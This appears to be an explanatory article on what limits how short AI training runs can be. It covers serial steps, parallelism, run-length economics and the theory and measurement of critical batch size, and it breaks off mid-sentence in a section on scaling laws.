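# Critical batch size and the limits on shortening AI training runs

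## What determines how long a training run takes

A training run is the long computation that turns a neural network with random weights into a working AI model. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and the largest networks have more than a trillion of them. Training a language model, the type of system behind chatbots and coding agents, starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text by processing trillions of words. Frontier runs, the largest of their day, use thousands of chips for months.

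A lab can shorten a training run by adding chips and splitting the arithmetic among them. This works very well up to a point. Beyond that, the speedup is limited because very large batches of text waste data, each update of the weights takes some minimum time regardless of the number of chips, and big clusters break down often.

The length of a training run also affects how quickly AI systems could improve AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, with no human involvement. Such a system could benefit from a better prompt or tool immediately, but it would benefit from a better pretraining method only after a new run.

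### Tokens, loss and training steps

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a vocabulary size of about 128,000. During pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, whose loss fell to roughly 1.7 by the end. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the correct token.

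Pretraining loss is adequate for comparing one way of pretraining with another. A researcher fixes a target loss, measures it on the same text for every run, and compares how much data and time each run needs to reach it. But pretraining loss doesn't fully measure a model's ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

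For each weight in the network, the gradient gives the amount the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set before each update would be far too slow, so the program estimates it from a batch, which is a sample of the tokens. Each training step uses one batch to make one update.

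Each training step needs the weights produced by the previous one. Chips can split the work within a step, but the steps a run needs to reach its target loss must be done in series, however many chips are available.

A small run makes the quantities concrete. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a language model that its makers pretrained on four GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, for a bill of about $1,167. The run took 95,367 steps of about a million tokens each and lasted about 76 hours, which comes to 2.9 seconds a step. Larger runs look like this:

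| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HobbyLM-1B | 100 billion | 1.05 million | 95,367 |
| Instella-MoE | 7.1 trillion | 16.8 million | about 423,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | up to 75.5 million | at least 424,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | at least 350,000 |

The step counts in the last three rows are tokens divided by batch size. For the two DeepSeek models they are lower bounds, since both runs started with smaller batches and increased them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 330 times as many tokens as HobbyLM-1B but needed only about four times as many steps, because its batches were much larger. With a million tokens per step, the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run would have needed more than 31 million steps, which would take almost three years at HobbyLM-1B's pace.

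### Splitting the work among chips

Data parallelism is the simplest way to split a training step across chips. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the batch. The groups compute their gradients separately, average them over the cluster's network, and all make the same update. Adding copies makes each step faster as long as the batch is large enough to divide among them. This pushes labs towards larger batches and eventually towards the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch uses much more data but saves few steps.

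A model with a trillion weights does not fit in the memory of one chip, so labs also split the model. In pipeline parallelism, successive chips hold successive layers of the network. The program cuts the batch into small pieces and feeds them in one at a time, so the first chip can start on the second piece while the next chip processes the first piece. Some chips still sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

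Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer across chips. Most of a layer's arithmetic is multiplying large matrices. Each chip multiplies by its own slice of a matrix, then exchanges partial results with its neighbours. These exchanges happen several times per layer, so the method is practical only among chips with very fast links, usually those in the same server or rack.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts networks, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, and each token is sent to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in a layer and activates six for each token, plus one that every token uses, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights are used for any one token. Instella-MoE's developers split its experts eight ways.

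Big runs combine several of these methods. DeepSeek's engineers used data, pipeline and expert parallelism, and for very long texts they also split each one across chips.

### Two formulas for wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start of a run and its end, as opposed to the amount of computation in it. The first formula holds for any run:

> wall-clock time = (serial steps × step time) ÷ effective training time

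Step time is the number of seconds one step takes, including communication between chips. Effective training time is the fraction of wall-clock time, say 0.9, in which the run makes lasting progress. The rest is lost to failures, restarts and repeated work. For a run with 350,000 steps, each second of step time adds about four days.

While chips are the limit, a second formula gives the same answer from different quantities:

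> wall-clock time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization × effective training time)

An operation is one addition or one multiplication. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform in ideal conditions, and utilization is the share of that speed that training achieves while it is running.

The total number of operations in a training run is easy to estimate. Passing a token forward through the network takes roughly two operations per active weight, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more, so the total is about 6 × active weights × tokens. *KITE* (2026), a paper on expanding language models, follows the same convention. Its reference model uses 3.89 billion operations per token in the forward pass and trained on 443 billion tokens. Three times the product of those numbers is 5.17 × 10^21, which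 matches the total in the paper. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule gives about 10^25 operations.

A mid-sized run illustrates the second formula. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens with 320 A100 GPUs in about 21 days. The rule of six puts the total near 5.8 × 10^22 operations. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so 320 of them at full speed would have finished in a little under seven days. The run took three times as long, so the product of utilization and effective training time was roughly a third. The estimate is crude because the rule of six ignores some of the work that this unusual model does, but a gap of that size between peak and actual speed is ordinary.

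The two formulas agree in a chip-limited run because step time is the number of operations in one step divided by the cluster's actual speed. They give different results when adding chips no longer shortens the step.

Each limit on speed affects a particular term in the formulas. Beyond the critical batch size, larger batches hardly reduce the number of serial steps. Communication and fixed delays increase step time, which appears as lower utilization in the second formula. Hardware failures reduce effective training time in both formulas. The choice of model size and data determines the total operations.

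Reduced utilization and a slow startup both delayed the training of Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion weights. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that throughput dropped from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when the developers went from 16 servers to 60. These figures only make sense per GPU, so 3.75 times the hardware gave about 2.9 times the speed, until the engineers recovered throughput by changing how they divided the model among the chips. Another time, a data-loading bottleneck made the job take more than eight hours to start. One such delay is a tolerable 1% or so of a month-long run, but repeating it after every failure would waste far more time.

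A run is chip-limited if more chips would make it faster, and step-limited if its steps are already as few and as short as possible, so more chips would not speed it up.

### How long frontier runs last

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the length of frontier language-model training runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It based the estimate on 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when released. Epoch expected run lengths to reach an economic limit of about nine months around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029 for that date. Those central estimates imply run lengths of roughly six months in May 2026 and a little over four months in May 2025.

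Few developers publish more recent figures. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights, whose developers would be expected to be relatively open. Only two releases met the audit's requirement for disclosing the compute used in the final training run, and only two met its requirement for disclosing development time. Some of the others gave GPU-hours or compute budgets, but without enough detail to count.

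Kaplan disclosed in his December 2026 post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that set new benchmark records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a short LessWrong post, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less", and passes on a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that the very largest Claude models could still have used more. He also infers from the published loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue pretraining existing models. If he is right, it is no longer obvious where one run ends and the next begins, and a single figure for run length is less meaningful.

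The economic ceiling comes from an argument by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose that a lab has a fixed budget and a deadline *T*, and that it buys its chips at the moment *S* when the run starts. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. By the deadline the lab will have performed a number of operations proportional to

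> e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting a training run later gives a lab faster chips but less time to use them. If the run starts at *S* and must end at *T*, and the chip speed a lab can buy with a fixed budget grows at a rate *g* per year, a short delay *d* raises speed by a fraction *gd* and cuts running time by a fraction *d* ÷ (*T* − *S*). These effects balance when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best length for a run is 1/*g* years. A lab that runs for longer will do less computation by *T* than a rival that spends the same money but starts 1/*g* years before *T*.

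The optimal run length then depends on what *g* includes. With hardware progress alone, at 0.281 a year, Sevilla and colleagues get about 3.6 years. Algorithms also improve, and a lab more or less fixes its training recipe when the run begins, so it has a second reason to start later. Adding 0.541 for algorithms shortens the optimum to 1.2 years. Growing budgets are a third reason, and including them shortens it to 6.5 months, or 10.2 months if the lab can add newly bought chips during the run.

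Epoch AI later redid the calculation with hardware improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of three. These factors correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.30 and 1.10 a year, which add up to 1.40, and 1 ÷ 1.40 years is 8.6 months. The interval around this estimate, 6.1 to 14.2 months, is wide mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the same formula gives 5.7 months. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for what Anthropic's models achieve with so little compute, which is some reason to think the optimal length is now towards the short end of the interval.

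This argument sets an upper limit on the useful length of a run but doesn't address how short a run could be. It compares runs by how much computing they get for a given sum of money, and it assumes that the lab owns its chips. Sevilla and colleagues note that a lab renting a small part of a large pool of chips does best instead to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many more GPUs.

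A lab can choose both how long a training run takes and when it starts. If it owns a fixed number of chips and doesn't need the model until spring, it can let the run take all winter. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The purpose, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no technical limit forced the delay.

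For this reason, a three-month run is not evidence that three months is the minimum. Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations and uses chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, with 40% utilization and 90% effective training time. The second formula gives 129 days on 25,000 chips and 32 days on 100,000. Taken literally, it also gives two days on 1.6 million chips, but if the run needed as many steps as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the cluster would have to complete two steps every second.

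## Gradient noise and the critical batch size

A lab with 1.6 million chips could take fewer steps than in that example by putting more tokens into each batch, but this helps only while the extra tokens improve the estimate of the gradient. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) roughly estimates the batch size at which that improvement runs out.

A batch is like an opinion poll. Polling a thousand people instead of ten gives a much better idea of how a country will vote, but polling a million instead of a hundred thousand hardly changes the estimate. The useful size of a poll depends on how much people disagree. Similarly, the useful batch size depends on how much the best direction to move the network's weights varies between training examples.

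### The batch gradient as an estimate

Let G be the true gradient, which is the gradient averaged over all the data and has one number per weight. The gradients of individual examples scatter widely around G, and the covariance matrix Σ describes this scatter. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances for the individual weights, and their sum, tr(Σ), is the total variance.

The program sees only the average gradient over a batch of B examples, which can be called Gest. If the examples are independent, Gest equals G on average, and its covariance is

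> Σ ÷ B

Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the gradient estimate. For language models, batch size is naturally measured in tokens, because McCandlish and colleagues varied the number and length of the text sequences in a batch and found that the total number of tokens mattered most.

### The best step and what it gains

The cost of the noise depends on the shape of the loss. Close to the current weights, a quadratic function approximates the loss well. Its curvature is in the Hessian H, a matrix that records how quickly the slope changes in each direction. If the optimizer moves the weights by ε × Gest in the downhill direction, the new loss is approximately

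> L − ε GᵀGest + ½ ε² GestᵀH Gest

Here L is the current loss and ε is the step size, or learning rate. The second term is the decrease in loss from stepping downhill, and the third is the increase from overshooting as the loss surface curves back up.

Now average over all the batches the program might have drawn. In the second term the noise cancels out, leaving ε|G|², where |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient. The third term contains Gest twice, so the noise doesn't cancel there. It adds the scatter weighted by the curvature:

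> expected loss = L − ε|G|² + ½ ε² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

This is a parabola in ε, and its lowest point is at

> best ε = |G|² ÷ [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

Putting that value back into the parabola gives an expected fall in the loss of ½|G|⁴ divided by the same bracket. With an infinitely large batch, the noise term disappears and the fall reaches its maximum, ΔLmax = ½|G|⁴ ÷ GᵀHG. Comparing the two gives the central result:

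> ΔL = ΔLmax ÷ (1 + Bnoise/B), where Bnoise = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG

Bnoise is the gradient noise scale. When the batch is a hundredth of the noise scale, each step achieves about 1% of the maximum gain, and doubling the batch almost doubles that. When the batch equals the noise scale, each step achieves half the maximum gain. When the batch is ten times the noise scale, each step achieves 91%, and doubling the batch raises this only to 95%.

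The best step size also equals its noiseless maximum divided by (1 + Bnoise/B), so a larger batch helps mostly by making a larger step safe. If a lab starts with a batch far below the noise scale and the best step size for it, then enlarges the batch without changing the step size, the gain per step can at most double, however large the batch. A step more than twice the best size increases the expected loss.

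### The simple noise scale

For a model with a trillion weights, H has 10^24 entries, and nobody can write it down. McCandlish and colleagues therefore mostly used a simpler version. It assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which makes H a multiple of the identity matrix. H then cancels out of the fraction:

> Bsimple = tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²

The simple noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared size of the true gradient. When the batch size equals this ratio, the expected squared error in the batch gradient equals the squared size of the true gradient.

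The team acknowledged that the assumption of equal curvature is unrealistic. Suppose a model has two weights, the true gradient is 1 for each, and the variances across examples are 100 and 900. The simple noise scale is then 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500. If the loss curves nine times as steeply along the first weight, the full noise scale is (9 × 100 + 1 × 900) ÷ (9 + 1) = 180. If it curves nine times as steeply along the second, the full noise scale is 820. In the networks the team trained, the two noise scales usually differed by a small and fairly constant factor.

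Measuring the simple version of the noise scale takes almost no extra computation in a data-parallel run. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ). The run already produces gradients at two sizes, one for each group's portion and one for the whole batch. Suppose the squared length is 11 for portions of 1,000 tokens and 1.1 for the full batch of 100,000. Then |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 10,000, and their ratio gives a noise scale of 10,000 tokens. Single measurements are erratic, so the program averages both quantities over many steps before dividing.

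### The trade-off between data and steps

So far the argument concerns a single step. With batch size B, a run needs 1 + Bnoise/B steps to make the progress of one noiseless step. Let Smin be the number of noiseless steps it would take to reach the target loss. Adding up over the run gives the actual number of serial steps, S, and multiplying by B gives the number of tokens, D:

> S = Smin (1 + Bcrit/B)
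>
> D = Dmin (1 + B/Bcrit)

Bcrit is the noise scale averaged over the noiseless steps, and Dmin is Bcrit × Smin. Subtracting 1 from S/Smin leaves Bcrit/B, and subtracting 1 from D/Dmin leaves B/Bcrit. Their product is always 1:

> (S/Smin − 1)(D/Dmin − 1) = 1

To measure the critical batch size, researchers train to the same target loss at many batch sizes, fit this curve to the results, and read off Smin and Dmin. They define the critical batch size as Dmin ÷ Smin, which the theory predicts will be close to the averaged noise scale. At this batch size, data and steps are both twice their minimum, which makes this the half-efficiency definition.

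For example, a run that needs at least 10 trillion tokens and at least 200,000 steps has a critical batch size of 50 million tokens.

| Batch size ÷ Bcrit | Tokens per step | Data ÷ Dmin | Total tokens | Steps ÷ Smin | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 million | 1.1 | 11 trillion | 11 | 2,200,000 |
| 0.2 | 10 million | 1.2 | 12 trillion | 6 | 1,200,000 |
| 1 | 50 million | 2 | 20 trillion | 2 | 400,000 |
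| 4 | 200 million | 5 | 50 trillion | 1.25 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 500 million | 11 | 110 trillion | 1.1 | 220,000 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical value to the critical value cuts the number of steps by 82% and requires 82% more data. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by only 45% and multiplies the data by 5.5. If the lab keeps the step time constant by adding chips in proportion to the batch, it needs ten times as many chips for that 45% reduction.

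This run needs at least 200,000 steps at any batch size. At two seconds a step, it would take at least 4.6 days on any number of chips, and approaching that time would require an enormous amount of data. To finish sooner, the lab would have to make each step faster or change the training method to reduce Smin.

### Converting between definitions

Twice the minimum data is a lot, and some later studies use the stricter 20% critical batch size, following a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues. On the curve, requiring 20% more data than the minimum means 1 + B/Bcrit = 1.2, so the 20% critical batch size is a fifth of the half-efficiency one. In the table it is 10 million tokens, at which the run needs six times the minimum number of steps. Because of the fivefold difference between the definitions, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues multiplied the figures from Zhang and colleagues by five before comparing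 them with their own in *Power Lines* (2025), a study of language-model pretraining at the chip company Cerebras.

The factor of five is exact only if the curve fits and the overhead is measured against the minimum data. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of noise-scale measurements, instead measures the 20% overhead relative to a run at a base batch size. If that base is 5% of Bcrit, the baseline run already uses 5% more data than the minimum, and the 20% overhead is reached at 26% of Bcrit.

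"Critical batch size" has other definitions too. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) notes that theorists define it as the batch size that minimizes total computation, while systems researchers often mean the largest efficient batch for an entire run. A figure quoted without its definition could easily be off by a factor of five.

### The 2018 experiments

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and agents that play video games. For each task they ran a coarse grid of batch sizes and learning rates, then a finer search over learning rates at every batch size, widening the search whenever the best value lay at its edge. They also set a series of performance targets, such as training error rates from 20% down to 0.4% for a classifier of photographed house numbers. For each target and batch size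 they picked the run that reached the target fastest, then fitted the trade-off curve to the numbers of steps and examples those runs used.

Critical batch sizes ranged from about 20 images, for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations for the five-a-side version of Dota 2. The team compared them with the simple noise scale from one well-tuned run of each task. These are some of the averages over training, which put the ends of the range at slightly different values:

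| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing house numbers | images | 40 | 2 |
| Classifying handwritten digits | images | 200 | 900 |
| Classifying house numbers | images | 500 | 4,000 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Seven Atari games | frames | 400 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
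| Dota 2, one against one | frames | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | frames | over 8 million | 24 million |

The sweep for the last row would have taken too much compute, so the team used the batch size of OpenAI's existing Dota agent as a lower bound. The top of the range is therefore an estimate.

The trade-off curve fitted most tasks well, but the noise scale was a rougher guide to the critical batch size. It was usually within a factor of ten, but it was 20 times too low for the reconstruction network, and too high for the image classifiers and most of the Atari games. The team had no explanation for the pattern. The prediction for the house-number classifier improved when the team estimated the full noise scale by trying many step lengths along gradients from batches of different sizes. This is some evidence that ignoring curvature causes part of the error. A lab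 can use a measurement this coarse to decide whether to consider batches of thousands or millions, but not to decide whether the next doubling is worth the extra compute.

Both quantities also grew during training, typically by a factor of ten or more. The language model's critical batch size was about 700 tokens early in training, compared with an average of 100,000. The formula helps explain this growth, because the true gradient shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum, while the scatter among examples stays about the same. Language models of three sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss, and the larger ones reached higher noise scales only because they reached lower losses. These models were small networks of a type that labs no longer use for large language models, and researchers have since tested the noise scale on newer networks.

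### A parallel study without the noise scale

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, measured the same relationship at Google at about the same time, without trying to predict it. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of network, dataset and optimizer, and counted the steps needed to reach a fixed error on data outside the training set. They retuned the learning rate, and any momentum and learning-rate schedule, at every batch size, usually with 100 trials.

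In every workload, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps, then reduced it by less, and eventually made no difference. Perfect halving ended at a batch of 16 examples in one workload and 8,192 in another, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to about 65,536.

The choice of optimizer made a large difference. For a small image classifier, perfect halving ended at a batch size of 16 with plain gradient descent and at 256 with a form of momentum, a modification in which each update carries over part of the previous ones. The trade-off curve helps to explain this. Momentum gave no advantage at small batch sizes, so the minimum data stayed the same, but it saved steps at large batch sizes, so the minimum number of steps fell. The critical batch size, Dmin ÷ Smin, therefore increased. The formula for the noise scale does not include the optimizer, so measuring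 gradient noise alone could easily miss this effect.

Shallue and colleagues also found no evidence for the common worry that large batches produce models that do worse on new data, though some large-batch runs needed extra measures against overfitting. They traced much of the earlier disagreement to experimental design. Some researchers had tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a rule of thumb to set it for the others, which favours the size they tuned. Others had given every run the same number of passes through the data, so the large-batch runs took fewer steps and did worse as a result. When Shallue and colleagues gave every run the same number of steps, large batches did better.

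This matters for the theory because the derivation covers only training loss. If large batches had damaged performance on new data, the trade-off curve would have understated their drawbacks. But the study is also a reason to use the curve cautiously, because the usual rules for adjusting the learning rate didn't hold across workloads. Shallue and colleagues recommended tuning everything again after each change of batch size, which no lab can afford to do for a frontier run.

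### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which moves the weights directly along the estimated gradient. Most language-model developers have used Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. McCandlish and colleagues found that the trade-off curve also fit runs that used Adam, but got mixed results when they computed the noise scale from gradients rescaled as Adam rescales them.

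More recent papers differ on whether an analysis of plain gradient descent is enough for other optimizers. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, with the right scaling parameters, is enough in practice to model networks trained with Adam. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* treats the 2018 noise scale as a special case and derives different ones for optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient component or that transform whole matrices of weights at once.

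The derivation also assumes that each step should lower the loss as much as possible right away. This greedy approach would be fine if the loss surface were shaped like a round bowl, but a real network's loss surface is more like a long, narrow valley. The gradient points mostly at the opposite wall, so the weights bounce from side to side as they move slowly along the floor. According to McCandlish and colleagues, if every step is the greedily best one along the true gradient, the loss falls quickly for a few steps, and then the steps become tiny and progress almost stops.

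In ordinary training runs, the same team found that updates settled at about twice the length that would have lowered the loss most. In the parabola above, a step of twice the best length does not lower the loss, yet these networks were still learning, so the formula for ΔL poorly predicts how much a step lowers the loss. The trade-off curve needs only the relative speed of training at different batch sizes, and the experiments support it on that point.

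An untuned learning rate also distorts the measurement. When the team temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 mid-run, the noise scale rose by the same factor, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. A higher ratio keeps the weights further up the walls of the loss valley, where the true gradient is larger relative to the noise. A lab that measures the noise scale with too low a learning rate would therefore overestimate the critical batch size.

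Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the quadratic approximation more directly in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a language model with 150 million weights on three billion tokens. At every tenth of the run, they saved the model, replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation around that point, and trained on the replacement for the next tenth. Starting from the 90% mark, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth of its true value for at least 8.4% of the run, at all three batch sizes they tried. Starting from the 10% and 20% marks, it stayed that accurate for no more than 0.3% of the run.

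The 2018 derivation requires much less, since its quadratic has to hold for only one step. At the middle batch size in this experiment, 0.3% of the run is about 140 steps. The early failures do suggest that the loss changes shape quickly at first, so a noise scale measured at the start of a run would be a poor guide to the rest of it. Agreement was also very poor when Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, as McCandlish and colleagues did in most of their tasks.

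Meterez and colleagues then varied the learning rate and batch size around each saved point to see which combinations made the quadratic model diverge. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the outcome depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so noise set the limit. With 1,024 sequences, the learning rate had a fixed ceiling, as it would if curvature alone set the limit. These results agree with the 2018 formula, in which the best step size grows in proportion to the batch size when batches are small and levels off when they are large. The study supports the general picture, but it covers one model size and one optimizer and does not check any particular value of the noise scale.

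The theory wrongly predicts that language models train most data-efficiently at a batch size of one, because D = Dmin (1 + B/Bcrit) increases with B. The prediction does hold in some simple systems. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) solves the case of a single artificial neuron with N inputs exactly and finds that learning per example is proportional to 1/(N + B + 1). The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to N + 1 + B, which is the same formula with a critical batch size of N + 1.

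Bergsma and colleagues found otherwise in language models. They trained a model with 610 million weights on 12.1 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, retuning the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights) for each. The loss was lowest, at 2.563, with 252 sequences per batch, or about half a million tokens. It rose to 2.592 with 1,008 sequences and 2.891 with 8,064. Smaller batches also did slightly worse, with a loss of 2.579 at 63 sequences. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that other optimizer settings also need retuning when batches are very small.

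This error does little harm to a lab trying to finish quickly, because the lab will be working at the large-batch end of the curve. But it does mean that Dmin is an extrapolation that no actual run quite reaches, and that the curve can't be used to find the optimal batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and amount of data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) proposes replacing the curve with a formula that has separate terms for batch size and number of steps. In that formula, the optimal batch size is greater than one and increases with the amount of data.

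## How the critical batch size grows in language-model training

The trade-off curve gives the critical batch size for one target loss. A lab planning a frontier run needs the value for a loss that no earlier run has reached, so it has to extrapolate from smaller runs. An early rule for doing this came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In their runs the critical batch size depended on the loss L and not directly on the size of the model:

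> Bcrit = B₀ ÷ L^(1/0.21), where B₀ is about 200 million tokens

The critical batch size is inversely proportional to the loss raised to the power 1/0.21, or about 4.8, so it doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. It is about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 7.4 million at a loss of 2.

A run can reach a lower loss because the model is larger or because it trained on more data, and this law predicts the same critical batch size in either case. Later researchers separated the two effects and found that the critical batch size depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model.

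### Separating data from model size

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on C4, a public collection of web text. They set a target loss for each model by training it on about 20 tokens per weight, in batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens each. That ratio of tokens to weights, known as Chinchilla-optimal, makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They then counted the steps each model needed to reach its target loss at other batch sizes, from 64 to 16,384 sequences.

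Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the planned end of a run, but in this design nobody knew in advance when a run would reach its target. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out noise much as a falling learning rate does. This worked better than the usual schedule for batches above half a million tokens, but slightly worse for small batches. They chose the learning rate and momentum on a model with 151 million weights, then retuned two other settings for every model and batch size.

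The paper fits the number of steps for each model to the trade-off curve *a* + *b*/B, where *a* is the minimum number of steps and *b* is the minimum data. The table shows the half-efficiency critical batch size, *b*/*a*, next to the 20% version that the paper reports.

| Model weights | Tokens in baseline run | Minimum steps | 20% critical batch size | Half-efficiency critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
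| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 1,294 | 0.38 million tokens | 1.1 million tokens |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 1,752 | 0.49 million | 1.7 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 2,095 | 0.71 million | 2.8 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 2,460 | 0.97 million | 4.0 million |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 3,897 | 1.30 million | 5.7 million |

Model size and data grow together in these runs, so the table can't show which of them causes the increase. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues held the model at 302 million weights and set target losses corresponding to 0.28 to 4 times the Chinchilla amount of data. The 20% critical batch size grew as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. When they held the data at 3.07 billion tokens and varied the model, the critical batch size grew only as N^0.087, where N is the number of weights. A tenfold increase in data therefore multiplies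 the critical batch size by about 3, while a tenfold increase in model size raises it by about 22%.

The fixed-data runs also test the 2020 law, under which the critical batch size depends only on the loss. After training on 3.07 billion tokens, a model with 1.2 billion weights should reach a loss about 11% lower than one with 151 million, according to a standard loss formula that Schaipp quotes. Under the 2020 law, the critical batch size would then be about 75% larger for the bigger model, but the fit by Zhang and colleagues gives an increase of about 20%.

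Several other choices made little difference. Curves for sequences of 512 to 4,096 tokens had nearly the same shape, and it didn't matter whether the team enlarged a model by making it wider or deeper. The exponent also changed little with the choice of overhead, from 0.48 at 10% to 0.44 at 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also give theoretical reasons for both results. As a network gets wider, with suitable starting weights and learning rates, its training path approaches a limit. Past some width, two networks that see the same batches have almost the same loss at every step, so they should share a critical batch size. To explain the effect of data, the team analysed linear regression trained by plain gradient descent. In that setting, the largest batch that does not slow learning grows as a power of the amount of data. The exponent can be anything from zero to nearly two-thirds, depending on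 how quickly the variance of the inputs and the strength of the signal fall from one direction to the next, so the theory gives a reason to expect growth but does not predict the exponent of 0.47.

### The coefficient and its units

Two coefficients for this law are in circulation, 22.91 and 17.75. Zhang and colleagues write it as 22.91 × D^0.47, with D labelled as billions of tokens. At 30 billion tokens that would give 113 sequences, but their own forecast for 30 billion is 2,833. The forecast works only if D is in millions of tokens and the batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. Converting both to single tokens changes the coefficient to 22.91 × 512 ÷ (10^6)^0.47, which is 17.75:

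> 20% critical batch size = 17.75 × D^0.47

The two coefficients therefore describe the same law in different units. Using 22.91 with everything in tokens makes the batch 29% too large. Bergsma and colleagues used it that way when they compared the law with their own, so their comparison is unreliable.

### A second measurement with a different method

Bergsma and colleagues let the learning rate decay over the planned length of each run, as most developers do. This makes it harder to measure how much data is needed to reach a target loss, because a single run can't be used to measure the final loss for several amounts of data. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than the final loss of a run half as long.

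They solved this by fitting curves. At each batch size, they trained a model on several different amounts of data and fitted a power law to the final losses. Reading that curve backwards gives the number of tokens needed to reach any loss within its range. Doing this at every batch size, for one target loss, gives a set of points to which they fitted the trade-off curve. The fit gives one value of the minimum data, Dmin, and one of the critical batch size. Repeating the procedure for other target losses and model sizes showed how the two are related. In sequences of 2,048 tokens, the half-efficiency critical batch size came to 0.0471 × Dmin^0.462. In tokens, it is

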